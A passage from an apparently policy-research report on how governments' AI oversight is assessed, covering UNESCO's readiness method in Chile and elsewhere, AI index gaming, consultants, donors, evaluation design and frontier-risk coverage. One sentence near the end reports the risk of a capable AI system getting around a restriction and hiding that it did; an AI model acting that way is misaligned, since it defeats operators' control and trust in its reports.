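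Most of that evidence is unpublished, which is one reason to send assessors to visit. They can ask to see a file and interview the person who wrote it, and as outsiders they have less to lose from a poor grade than the ministry they are assessing. They may not be neutral, though, because a government that sends assessors abroad will later be assessed itself. Visits to assess AI oversight would also need experienced inspectors, and many countries have none to send. The work is slow. FATF and its partners published 120 reports in about nine years. At that rate, covering GIRAI's 135 countries would take about a decade, by which time few of the AI systems in use at the start would still be running.

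FATF's effectiveness grades are still expert judgments. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder in each country, so researchers have not been able to check the grades against it as they checked the GHS Index against COVID-19 outcomes. They would have the same difficulty with AI assessments, and the pandemic studies suggest that counting AI incidents, the obvious check, would give misleading results.

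Two problems that distorted the early COVID-19 studies would also distort comparisons of AI readiness scores with later harm. Countries with a free press, public registers and active regulators will record more of the harm that AI does, so their oversight will look worse. Countries that use more AI will also have more incidents, just as countries with more old people had more deaths. A researcher would have to estimate how much harm goes unrecorded and divide the total by how much AI each country uses, but neither figure exists in comparable form for many countries. Epidemiologists could at least use excess deaths, because many states register every death whatever its cause, but no state registers every mistaken decision made with the help of software.

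If AI emergencies are rare, it would be harder to test whether readiness scores predict how well governments handle them. Suppose that each year five countries out of 100 have an AI emergency serious enough to test their government, and that governments with high scores handle 60 per cent of these emergencies well, compared with 40 per cent for those with low scores. A researcher would need about 95 emergencies in each group, or 38 years of data, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A single worldwide emergency would test many governments at once, as COVID-19 did, but a government that handled it well might handle a different kind of emergency badly.

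Frequent, small failures are a more practical test. An auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 benefit claims that an AI system had flagged, have caseworkers recheck them without seeing the system's answer, and count how many of the errors they found the agency had already caught and corrected. Repeating this in several countries would show whether those with high scores catch more of their mistakes. It would not show whether they could handle a dangerous failure of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), which may require different skills.

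Even such a comparison would answer only part of the question, because governments and researchers have no agreed measure of what good AI oversight achieves, whereas almost everyone agrees that a pandemic response should reduce deaths. If a regulator withdraws no AI systems in a year, the systems might be working well, or the regulator might not have checked them. People who agree about the facts can also disagree about how many wrongly flagged claims are acceptable in return for catching a fraud.

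## Records of what governments did after an AI assessment

There is no agreed measure of good AI oversight, but researchers can still check whether governments did anything differently after an AI assessment. UNESCO's RAM is the easiest to check because it ends in written recommendations, which anyone can compare with later laws and budgets. Index producers mostly publish scores, but some governments have announced the rank they want, so researchers can look at how those governments tried to reach it.

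### Missing evaluations

There is no known independent evaluation or academic study of the RAM's effects on governments. UNESCO reports that it submitted country reports for peer review at a forum in 2025, and is comparing the completed assessments and refining the method. This may well improve the questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether completing it led any government to oversee AI better.

Two outside reviews of UNESCO as a whole suggest why nobody has checked. MOPAN (2025), a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, found that UNESCO's evaluation office had more money and independence than in 2019, but that UNESCO's monitoring still lacked indicators of outcomes. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, written for the United Nations' inspection unit, found that UNESCO did not yet use evaluation findings systematically in its planning.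 Neither criticism is specific to the RAM, but an organisation that doesn't measure outcomes will struggle to say what the more than 70 participating countries gained.

### Chile

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM and has the fullest record. It already had a national AI policy dating from 2021. A committee of officials from several ministries formed on 4 August 2023, about 300 people took part in workshops around the country, and the report came out the same year.

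UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) mainly recommends updating the country's laws on data protection and cybersecurity and building UNESCO's Recommendation into the ethics part of its AI policy. indicelatam.cl's *RAM Methodology* lists further recommendations, including AI strategies for municipalities, studies of AI's effects on culture and the environment, and retraining for workers. It also lists a specialised body to oversee how the government carries out its AI policy, which is a different job from inspecting AI systems.

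In May 2024 the science ministry presented an updated AI policy, and the government sent Congress an AI bill. According to indicelatam.cl, the new policy included all the RAM's recommendations. The minister at the time, Aisén Etcheverry, called them "invaluable in focusing efforts" and said the findings had also gone into the bill. These are unusually direct links between an AI assessment and a government's decisions, but they were described by a minister whose department had helped to run the assessment.

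Foresight Consulting (2024), which collected the information for the RAM, gives a more modest account. The ministry already wanted to update its policy, and the RAM was "a complementary exercise". The assessment therefore probably influenced the content of the new policy more than the decision to write one. For example, workshop participants raised the effects of generative AI on culture and the creative industries, and the consultants recommended a working group on the subject.

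UNESCO had less influence on the bill. The Senate describes it as inspired by the European Union's AI Act, from which it takes its four levels of risk, as CNN Chile reported in *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The bill may also have originated before the assessment. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) dates it to 2023, probably because members of the lower house filed an AI bill that April, which Congress later combined with the government's.

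| Subject of the advice | Before the assessment | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | In place since 2021, and the ministry wanted to update it | Updated in May 2024 |
| Data protection | Bill in Congress since 2017 | Law published in December 2024, due to take effect two years later |
| Cybersecurity | Bill in Congress since 2022 | Law published in April 2024 |
| Body to oversee AI policy | None | Bill with a supervisory body still in the Senate |

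After the government changed, the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, criticised the bill in August 2026 for following European law and its emphasis on preventing risks. She said she would replace it with one inspired by the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). By October she was planning a bill with no risk categories, as Cooperativa reported in *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). The finance ministry and the president's advisers objected to her draft, partly because of a tax break for technology companies, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

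A Senate committee waited for the replacement in November and, when it didn't arrive, unanimously approved the older bill in principle. That bill would create a body to audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to about US$1.4 million. On 4 December the government filed its own version, which requires no prior authorisation for AI systems and leaves penalties to other laws, as Olmos and Rivera reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (2026).

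Three years after the assessment, Chile has a revised policy and two laws that were already in progress when it was done, but its Senate is still deciding whether there should be an AI regulator. *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, pointed out that no common rules require anyone to audit high-risk systems or to tell people when one influences a public decision. The data protection law may yet give the state some of these powers, but UNESCO deserves little credit for it because the bill was already six years old when UNESCO recommended such a law.

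Foresight Consulting wrote that Chile's AI strategy survived an earlier change of government because so many people helped draft it. The bill has faced more difficulty. Perhaps broad participation protects a strategy better than it protects a law that would let officials fine companies, but Chile is only one case.

### Indonesia, South Africa and Bangladesh

The records for these three countries contain much more about what was wrong than about what anyone did next.

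UNESCO launched the RAM in Jakarta on 27 May 2024. An official from Indonesia's communications ministry said there that its AI governance policy would take the RAM into account, and hoped the results would help the ministry enforce an existing circular on AI, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*. He made this promise before the assessment had produced any findings. UNESCO later highlighted that Indonesia spends only 0.2 per cent of its national income on research and will need nine million more technology workers by 2030. In August 2025 the ministry, by then renamed, published a draft AI roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for comment. The official had said that his ministry would draw up policy proposals in 2024 anyway, so a researcher would need to compare the drafts with an outline from before May 2024 to credit the RAM with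 any part of them.

In South Africa, UNESCO's assessment found that 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44 per cent. UNESCO also mentions inequality, jobs lost to automation and a shortage of AI businesses. These findings matter to the country's economy but don't address who may inspect an AI system. The country also had little written policy, and GIRAI scored it very low on that measure. The score is a useful baseline for judging the assessment's effect, but it came too early to show what that effect was.

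*Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), which draws on views from universities, industry and government, notes that in Oxford Insights' index the country lags on technology and data despite stronger policy intent. UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is dated 23 November 2025. The government had circulated a draft AI policy the year before, so a final policy adopted in 2026 would be weak evidence of the UNDP report's influence. A measure that was in no earlier plan, such as funding for a team of inspectors, would be better evidence. One year is also very little time to pass a law, hire people and start inspecting.

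In November 2025, UNESCO summarised its findings from these assessments and listed the gaps, but didn't say which ones governments had since closed. The United Nations had asked it about challenges, so the omission doesn't mean that governments did nothing. But UNESCO is the organisation best placed to keep a record of closed gaps, which would be the obvious first step towards an evaluation.

### Official ranking targets

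Saudi Arabia has the best-known target. Levy Yeyati reports that its national data and AI strategy aims to rank the country among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and in the top ten of the Open Data Index. He dates the strategy to 2024, but the Saudi Data and AI Authority launched it in October 2020, with a 2030 deadline.

Saudi Arabia's AI ranking target does not name an index, so the government can pick a favourable one when indexes disagree, as they often do. The country rose from 31st in Tortoise's Global AI Index in 2023 to 14th in 2024, meeting the target six years early. Investment may explain the rise, as may changes to Tortoise's indicators, but better strategy documents can't, because Tortoise had already ranked the country first in the world for government strategy in 2023. More important for oversight, the authority responsible for the target also supervises the country's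 data protection law, so it would have to investigate some of the same AI projects it is trying to multiply.

Other governments have set ranking targets too. In its 2021 strategy, Türkiye aimed to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indexes by 2025. In October 2024, Uzbekistan set a target for a specific index, aiming to reach the top 50 of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index by 2030.

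In the framework that Oxford Insights used until 2024, one of the four parts of the government pillar depended on a single question, whether the country had a national AI strategy. The government pillar made up a third of the total score, so a published strategy was worth up to about 8 points out of 100 (100 × 1/4 × 1/3). Uzbekistan's target was in its strategy, and publishing that strategy could itself move the country towards the target.

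Uzbekistan's ranking target proves only that somebody in the government is watching the ranking, not that the strategy is an example of gaming. A government might choose such a target because it is easy to explain, or because officials want an outside check on their own claims, and then fund and carry out the strategy.

### Whether governments "invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati makes the stronger claim that governments "invest for the index" at their citizens' expense, by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents and setting up showcase institutions. His supporting examples vary a good deal in quality.

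He argues, for example, that high scores on the IMF's index and AGILE reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before either index existed. Both indexes reward regulation, and the EU was already regulating, so its high scores could reflect that policy without having encouraged it. Similarly, he thinks Tortoise's index reinforces American support for venture capital, but the United States had a very large venture capital industry long before anyone ranked countries on AI.

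The United Arab Emirates is a better candidate for a government that acted to raise its ranking. Levy Yeyati writes that it set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. It appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, before the main AI indexes had ranked it, though general innovation rankings were already well established. Even if he is right about the motive, experts who move to Abu Dhabi and work there increase the country's ability to develop AI, so an index that measures talent should go up.

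He also mentions Brazil and Chile, which developed ethics and rights-based frameworks even though this earned them little credit in most rankings. He means this as a criticism of the indexes, but it is also evidence against a strong version of his claim, because these governments put effort into work that he believes the indexes ignored.

His most specific evidence of box-ticking is a footnote in which he writes that several Latin American countries have published national AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indexes such as Oxford Insights', even when the budgets for carrying them out were negligible. He calls this anecdotal and gives no country names or budget figures in the footnote. A government might also publish a strategy in English to reach investors, aid donors or foreign universities.

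The footnote partly conflicts with his complaint that indexes miss work documented in Spanish and Portuguese. If they do miss it, a government that translates a funded, working strategy is correcting an error in its score. Translation is box-ticking only when no money or work backs the document, so the budget matters more than the language. Someone could test the anecdote by listing the region's strategies, the dates of their English versions, the indexes' cut-off dates and the money that parliaments approved. If unfunded strategies repeatedly appeared in English just before a cut-off, that would be fairly strong evidence of box-ticking.

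A government plan for climbing an AI index, like India's 46 proposals for climbing the World Bank's ranking, would be even stronger evidence, but none of Levy Yeyati's examples includes one. His claim is plausible, given how the indexes award points and how governments reacted to older rankings, but his examples do not establish it.

To reduce the problem, Levy Yeyati proposes an adaptive index. Every country would be measured on some shared basic indicators and would then choose further "tracks", such as innovation or social resilience, to match its priorities. This would stop a poor country from pursuing patents it has no use for. But a government could also choose the track on which it already does best, and one that wanted to avoid questions about enforcement might choose a track that doesn't cover it.

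### Why before-and-after stories mislead

Chile adopted a policy after its assessment, but the assessment may not be the only cause. Governments decide whether and when to take part, and those already planning reform have the most reason to do so. Foresight Consulting says that countries may resist an assessment if they expect to do badly, and that Chile co-operated because its science ministry wanted a new policy.

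Other early participants were also well advanced. Two Dutch ministries commissioned their country's assessment, and TNO Vector reported the result under the title *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*. El Salvador prepared its report with an existing national AI agency and had data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India's IT ministry released its report at an international AI summit India hosted, according to the CADE Project's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Governments this interested in AI would probably have published more policies in the next few years whatever UNESCO did.

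AI policies were multiplying across the developing world anyway, so almost any event could seem to have caused a new one.

Self-reporting adds to the problem. Foresight Consulting found that Chilean officials were slow to answer questions individually but talked freely in a group, as long as nobody called it an evaluation. Its heading for this lesson was that policymakers are eager to share how they use AI "even if they are not!" Officials who overstate their use of AI may also overstate what they have done since an assessment.

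### How a staggered comparison would work

UNESCO has brought countries into the RAM in waves, as donors provided funding. One series of projects covered four countries, then five, then six. Another covered six, then twelve, then six more, and a third covers 18. The total is 57, though this may count some countries more than once. The delays between waves make it possible to compare countries that UNESCO assessed early with countries that had signed up but were still waiting.

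The table gives an invented example, in which the outcome is the share of countries whose AI regulator has its own budget.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed in 2023 | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Not assessed until 2026 | 5% | 25% | +20 points |

The share rose by 30 points in the countries assessed early and by 20 points in those still waiting, so the assessment's estimated effect is 30 − 20 = 10 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes they would have changed by the same amount if UNESCO had assessed neither. Researchers can partly check this assumption with data from before 2022. If the early group had already been gaining two points a year on the other, six of the ten points would reflect that trend rather than the RAM.

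Assessed countries must be compared with countries still waiting for an assessment, but common statistical methods can break this rule without the researcher noticing. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that when countries are treated at different times, a standard regression also compares those treated later with those treated first. Suppose every country hires five AI inspectors a year anyway, and an assessment leads it to hire five more in the first year and ten more in the second. In the year a late country is assessed, it hires ten inspectors, while a country assessed a year earlier hires 15. The comparison gives an effect of −5, although the assessment increased hiring in both countries.

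Good data on outcomes would be harder to get than good statistics. RAM reports can't supply the data because UNESCO designed the method as a process for one country at a time and, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, it has no fixed rubric for comparing policies. Scoring successive versions of each country's policies with a framework like the one Prabhakar and colleagues use would show how the documents changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) measures capacity with indicators that include a dedicated governance budget, a lead department and a national AI safety institute, mostly using public records. Researchers would need such figures for every year since about 2019, for countries awaiting assessment as well as those already assessed. They would also need the numbers of inspectors, inspections and corrections, which few governments publish.

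They would also need the dates when each government first asked to take part, when the work began and when the report came out. A ministry may start drafting a law as soon as its officials see the questionnaire. If researchers counted from the report's publication, they would treat that law as one the country would have drafted anyway.

Some bias would remain even with all these data:

- Keen governments probably went first. Comparing them with others that had also signed up helps, but the most eager reformers may still be in the early waves.
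- Donors chose regions. The second series concentrated on Africa and small island states, where other aid programmes for digital government might have begun in the same years.
- Waiting countries may learn from the early ones. UNESCO promotes Chile as a model, and TNO Vector reports that other countries have asked the Dutch how to follow the method. If a waiting country copies a reform, the RAM's effect looks smaller than it is.
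- Assessed countries have better records. An assessment may uncover a regulator's budget that nobody had published before, which would look like an improvement.

The small number of countries also makes effects hard to detect. Suppose that 25 per cent of countries would have a working AI regulator without an assessment. A simple comparison of 35 assessed countries with 35 waiting ones would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if assessments raised that share to about 56 per cent. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take roughly 150 countries in each group, or 300 in total, which is more than exist. Yearly data and finer measures, such as staff numbers, would help, but a modest effect could still go unnoticed.

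When more governments ask to take part than UNESCO can assess in a year, it could address the first of these biases by using a lottery to decide who goes first. The early and late groups would then be equally keen on average. Every government would still be assessed, though some would have to wait. With only six countries in a wave, chance alone could put most of the reformers in one group, so UNESCO would have to run the lottery over several waves and collect the same data from every government in it.

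## Who carries out and pays for the assessments

UNESCO's RAM can build oversight capacity by teaching officials what their government lacks, but consultants do much of the work and may learn the most from it. UNESCO states in its published methodology that an independent consultant or research organisation will conduct each assessment, with support from the national team. The annex for field offices instead puts the national team in the lead and makes hiring a consultant optional. One consultant may cover several countries, depending on the funds available.

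### The consultant's job

UNESCO's calls for bids suggest that consultants usually do most of the work. UNESCO's *RAM and multistakeholder consultation, and preparation of AI readiness country report* (2025) sought an organisation to run the whole exercise in Ukraine in six months. The contractor would find the people to consult, fill in the questionnaire, hold the consultations and write the country report, including its recommendations on regulation and institutions. It would also prepare speeches and social media posts for the launch events. Its lead expert needed a master's degree or equivalent, five years' work on the ethics, law or governance of AI, and excellent Ukrainian and English.

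The contractor would convene the national steering committee that was supposed to oversee the project. That committee would probably supervise the contractor less strictly than one the government had set up.

UNESCO's *National consultant for conducting the AI readiness assessment in Kazakhstan* (2025) describes much the same job for an individual.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Organisations only | Individuals, alone or in teams of up to three |
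| Where the contractor works | Based in the country or travelling there | Based in the country |
| Consultations | At least three, in person | Two in person and three online |
| Findings from the questionnaire | End of month 2 | Month 2 |
| Report with recommendations | End of month 4 | Month 4, after an event to validate the draft |
| Last tasks | Launch event, summary for UNESCO's website, closing meeting | The same, plus Kazakh and Russian translations |

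Two months is enough to collect laws and statistics, but probably not to get a reluctant ministry to hand over a list of the algorithms it uses. A regulator would need that list more than another summary of the country's data protection law.

UNESCO did not state a fee in these calls. When it readvertised the Ukrainian contract in July 2025, it asked bidders to quote a monthly price for six months of full-time work (*Organization to complete the RAM and multistakeholder consultation*, 2025).

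Some consultants have even less contact with the government. UNESCO advertised a three-month contract to draft the final report for one country in a group of seven, using a completed questionnaire and the results of consultations. The consultant could work remotely except for some visits. A consultant who works from another country and writes up answers that other people gathered will find it hard to teach local officials much.

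UNESCO also uses consultants to manage the programme and to record what it has learned. In *Project Coordination Consultant*, it advertises a post supporting assessments in Africa and small island states, and it has sought another consultant to update its analysis of the country reports as a group. When these contracts end, UNESCO could lose knowledge in the same way as the governments it advises.

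### Expertise, independence and reused text

Governments have good reasons to use consultants. Few people know both AI and administrative law, and a small digital ministry may employ none of them. A consultant can start next month, while creating a civil service post might take a year. Consultants can also work on the assessment full time.

An outsider can also write that two ministries refuse to share data, which would be awkward for an official in either one. But the consultants still work closely with the government. Under UNESCO's call *SHS Individual Consultant*, the expert liaises with an information ministry that oversees the project for the government. Under another UNESCO call, *Non-Staff Consultant*, UNESCO and the government jointly form the team of experts, who then consult the government as they write their recommendations. In Kazakhstan, UNESCO counted experience with the digital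 ministry as an advantage. That experience helps a consultant get answers, but a consultant who hopes to work for the ministry again has a reason to criticise it gently.

For Sri Lanka's assessment, UNESCO excluded firms that had helped prepare the terms of reference, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants and contracts. This rule stops a firm from designing a contract for itself, but it doesn't stop the winning firm from seeking work from the ministries it has just assessed.

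Countries have divided the work in different ways:

- In Chile, UNESCO worked for a year with the government and Foresight's consultants.
- In the Netherlands, two ministries commissioned the assessment, and TNO Vector, part of a large Dutch research organisation, reported the results.
- El Salvador prepared its report with its national AI agency.

The Dutch and Salvadoran arrangements seem more likely to keep knowledge in the country, because the organisations were there before the assessment and had reasons to keep working on AI afterwards. Chile's arrangement involved more people than a small agency could have reached alone. But the roughly 300 people who joined its workshops were not all officials, and attending a workshop is very different from conducting an assessment. A better measure would be how many civil servants gathered evidence or drafted a chapter, and how many of them still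 work on AI.

Critics of consultants also worry that they reuse templates. UNESCO reuses text too when it hires consultants. It published a call for Georgia and the first call for Ukraine on the same day, in nearly identical words, and mistakenly told bidders for the Ukrainian contract to put "Georgia" in the subject of their proposals. The mistake is harmless, and standard terms make sense for a standard questionnaire. UNESCO also sets the format of the country reports, which makes them easier to compare.

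Reused recommendations would do more damage. If reports on countries with very different courts and budgets all recommended the same kind of new AI body, they would encourage governments to copy institutions they could not run. Researchers could check for this by comparing each report's recommendations with the problems it found.

A good recommendation can also fail because no official feels responsible for it. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Kazakh timetable includes a step for the government to assign each recommendation to a person and set a deadline. The consultant's last tasks are a closing document and a talk with UNESCO about possible future work. If a finance ministry later asks why the country needs eight AI inspectors, the consultant who proposed them may be working on another country's report.

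### Studies of what consultants leave behind

Studies of hospitals and factories give some idea of how much this matters. In a 2019 article, *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues followed 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those that spent more on management consultants tended to be less efficient. The consultants may have done harm, or struggling hospitals may have been more likely to hire them, and spending records can't fully separate the two explanations. The study also didn't measure whether hospital staff could do more for themselves after the consultants left.

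An experiment in India gives better evidence on what lasts. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free consulting for 20 textile plants. All 20 got a month of diagnosis, and 14 plants, in firms chosen at random, got four more months of help carrying out the advice. Productivity in those 14 rose 17 per cent in the first year compared with the six that got only the diagnosis.

Nine years after the experiment, the plants that had received the extra help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. They still used many more of the practices than the other plants did. So the benefit of outside help can last, but this depends partly on whether particular people stay.

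Under a typical RAM contract, the consultant finds the problems, recommends changes and leaves, much as happened at the six comparison plants. UNESCO offers some countries further support, so the comparison isn't exact. The experiment was also small and involved private firms, whose owners gain from higher productivity. A minister may gain nothing from a regulator that can inspect the ministry's own software. If so, four more months of help would achieve little.

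### Three donors

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission have paid for most of the known assessments. The foundation is an American charity endowed by the founder of a technology publishing company.

| Donor | Countries in each phase | Total | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGovern Foundation | 4, then 5, then 6 | 15 | $1.5 million grant in December 2024 |
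| Japan | 6, then 12, then 6 | 24 | Amount not given |
| European Commission | 18 | 18 | €4 million |

The McGovern total is uncertain. In a job advertisement a month later, UNESCO (2025) named 16 countries, nine from the first two phases and seven from the third (Angola, Djibouti, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Moldova and Oman).

The Commission's €4 million averages about €222,000 for each of its 18 countries, but only part of that pays for assessments. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same agreement covers a network of experts, an annual global forum and a toolkit for judges. The McGovern grant also funds civil society networks and "knowledge resources", according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI* (2024).

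These sums are small compared with the cost of oversight, so a donor can much more easily pay for an assessment that recommends a regulator than for the regulator itself. If an AI inspector cost €44,000 a year, including training and equipment, €222,000 would pay for five inspectors for one year.

Donors also influence which countries UNESCO assesses and what else it works on. Japan chose to support Africa and small island states, with an emphasis on gender inequality and discrimination. The third McGovern phase includes a toolkit on AI and the environment and a study of AI and gender. When the Commission's funding was announced, UNESCO said it would support the least developed countries (GCED Clearinghouse, 2023). The Commission has since paid for assessments in Ukraine and the Philippines, which are not on the United Nations' list of least developed countries. None of this is evidence that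 a donor altered a country's findings.

At least one UNESCO project deals with oversight more directly. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the project, in which UNESCO works with the EU and the Dutch Digital Infrastructure Authority on how public authorities should supervise AI. It includes case studies and training for those authorities. An inspector could use such training in the next inspection, whereas a country report mostly helps the people who decide whether to hire inspectors.

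### After the grant

The Commission's project ran from July 2023 to June 2026. Bids for the second Ukrainian contract closed on 22 July 2025, so a six-month assessment could not have finished before late January 2026. That left at most about five months to act on the report before the project ended, which is less time than most parliaments need to pass a law.

A government that wants to continue after that must use its own money or find another donor. It may also be able to ask for help from AI Ethics Experts without Borders, the network that UNESCO set up with the Commission's support. The third McGovern phase includes follow-up to completed assessments, so some countries get a second round of help, but more short expert visits would not give a regulator permanent staff.

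In June 2026, UNESCO (2026) sought a company to evaluate the Commission's project in all 18 countries. The company was to review documents, interview people involved, hold focus groups and run an online survey, finishing by mid-September. If UNESCO publishes the evaluation, it could partly make up for the lack of independent evaluations of the RAM. But it can't show what lasted after the grant, because the evaluation began as the grant ended. Evaluators would have to return around 2028 to find out.

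Evaluators could look first for permanent posts. If a civil servant hired to inspect AI systems is still in the job two years after the donor's last payment, that is good evidence that some capacity remained. An advertised post is weaker evidence, since a government may never fill it. Evaluators should also check whether anyone the consultant trained now holds such a post, because a country could have hired its inspectors for other reasons.

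A domestic budget line is another useful sign if the money reaches a regulator and the regulator spends it. A budget for "AI governance" might instead pay for a conference, so evaluators would need the year-end accounts as well as the budget that parliament approved at the start of the year.

A second assessment led by civil servants would show that they had learned the method. If they needed a consultant to find the same records again, the first assessment probably taught them little. Civil servants leading an assessment would also be grading their own government, so an outsider should check a sample of the answers.

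Governments can also build teams of internal consultants, who move between ministries but stay in public service. An EU-funded UNESCO project aims to develop such teams in Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Greece and Latvia (UNESCO, 2026). A similar team could carry out a country's next RAM and then help ministries act on it. The team would cost more than one six-month contract, and a small state might not have enough work for it unless the team also advised on subjects other than AI.

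### Index producers with governments as clients

UNESCO does not publish a ranking, but Oxford Insights both ranks governments and advises them. In the 2025 edition of the index by Iida and colleagues, the firm's chief executive calls it a privilege "to support many of them" as they work out how to use AI. The firm was already doing this kind of work in 2018, when it helped write a white paper for the British embassy in Mexico on what a Mexican AI strategy should contain. The framework it used for the index until 2024 gave points to countries that had a strategy.

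This is a possible conflict of interest, not evidence that anyone changed a score. A firm that sells advice might want its clients to rise in the index, because that would advertise its services. It might also hesitate to give a low score to a government that could become a client. But its reputation depends on readers trusting the index, and a public scandal would cost it more than most single contracts could bring in. The World Bank also had a reputation to protect, yet its paid advisory work gave staff a motive to favour Saudi Arabia.

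Iida and colleagues name the index's authors, researchers and advisory council. The council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director at AI Singapore, a national research programme. People with such jobs know how governments work, and naming them lets readers see the connection, but not whether they had any say over scores. Two further safeguards would be a list of the governments that pay the firm and a rule that nobody scores a country they have advised. The firm replaced its December 2025 report in January 2026. A log of every score that changed between the two versions, with reasons, would let readers check whether clients had gained.

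If clients scored higher than similar countries, favouritism would be only one possible explanation. The firm's advice might have worked, or the firm might know its clients' documents better and unintentionally raise their scores by finding evidence it would miss elsewhere.

Outside researchers could separate these explanations by rescoring 20 clients and 20 similar countries from the firm's evidence, without knowing which were clients. Suppose the firm's scores were on average four points higher than the researchers' for clients and one point higher for the other countries. Better policies could not explain the three-point difference, because both sets of scorers would have used the same documents. If there were no such difference, the researchers could search for new documents in all 40 countries. Finding many more for non-clients than for clients would suggest that the firm had searched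 more thoroughly in its clients' countries.

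## Whether the assessments cover frontier AI risks

An assessor with no clients can still score only the items on its list. UNESCO launched the RAM two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Recommendation it is based on was already a year old. Adams and colleagues also derive GIRAI's indicators from the Recommendation and related agreements, and Zeng and colleagues cite one of its articles for each of the AGILE Index's 17 dimensions. The three assessments therefore share a source that is older than most governments' concern with frontier AI, and they could easily share its omissions.

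### Three risks and six capacities

A large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. It covers many risks, three of which could do severe damage quickly.

AI models can help attackers find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. They can also explain to untrained people the steps in making a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make one. A highly capable system might also act against its operators' intentions, for example by getting around a restriction and hiding that it did.

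A regulator that can find and correct a faulty welfare algorithm may still be unable to deal with these risks. The damage can spread across borders within days, and it may start with a company over which the government has no authority. A state may need six capacities:

- **Information from developers.** A government needs a legal power to make companies hand over safety tests and explain how a model works. Otherwise it knows only what they choose to publish.
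- **People who can test models.** These may be civil servants or university researchers on call, as long as they can check a developer's claims for themselves.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies and public bodies must report harm and near misses to somebody who can spot a pattern.
- **Cyber and biosecurity response.** The state needs teams that can warn hospitals and banks and help them recover, and laboratories that can identify an unusual pathogen.
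- **Emergency decisions.** Somebody must have the authority to act within hours on incomplete evidence, for example by ordering a ministry to disconnect a system.
- **Channels to other governments and to AI laboratories.** Officials need contacts who will call them before a danger becomes public.

Digital ministries are usually responsible for AI policy, but they seldom run the cyber agency, the public health laboratories or the emergency committee. An assessment conducted mainly through a digital ministry will tend to miss what those bodies can do.

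### What the five assessments ask

In the table, "direct" means the assessors ask about the capacity itself, and "indirect" means they ask about something that tends to go with it. The marks for Oxford Insights and the OECD are based on the published descriptions of their pillars and areas, but an individual indicator may be more specific than its heading. The marks for the RAM apply to the 2023 questionnaire. UNESCO said in 2025 that it was refining the method, so a later version may fill some of the gaps.

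| Capacity | RAM | Oxford Insights 2025 | GIRAI 2026 | AGILE 2025 | OECD.AI 2026 | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | Direct | Absent | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | "Can regulators or courts request information about AI systems and their inner workings" (RAM) |
| People who can test models | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | "Number of AI researchers" (RAM) |
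| Incident reporting | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | "Number of AI-related risk cases/incidents & its ratio to GDP" (AGILE) |
| Cyber response | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | "Global Cybersecurity Index" (GIRAI and AGILE) |
| Biosecurity response | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent | "new risks to national safety and security" (Oxford Insights) |
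| Emergency decisions | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Absent | "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks" (Oxford Insights) |
| Channels to governments and laboratories | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | Direct for governments, absent for laboratories | Indirect | "Participation level in international AI governance actions/mechanisms" (AGILE) |

UNESCO comes closest to asking whether governments have the power to obtain information from developers, but its question is a follow-up to one about laws on redress for harm from AI. The follow-up doesn't apply to a country without such a law. UNESCO also doesn't ask whether this power covers foreign companies, and for most states every frontier developer is foreign.

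The indexes can also credit this power to the wrong government. Zeng and colleagues give every European Union member they cover full marks for a comprehensive AI law, because the EU's AI Act applies there. But under the Act, the European Commission, not national regulators, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. AGILE and GIRAI also give the United States no credit for a California law passed in September 2025, because they count only national or federal measures. Iida and colleagues call it the country's first frontier AI regulation. The law requires developers to monitor risks and be open about them, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to US$1 million.

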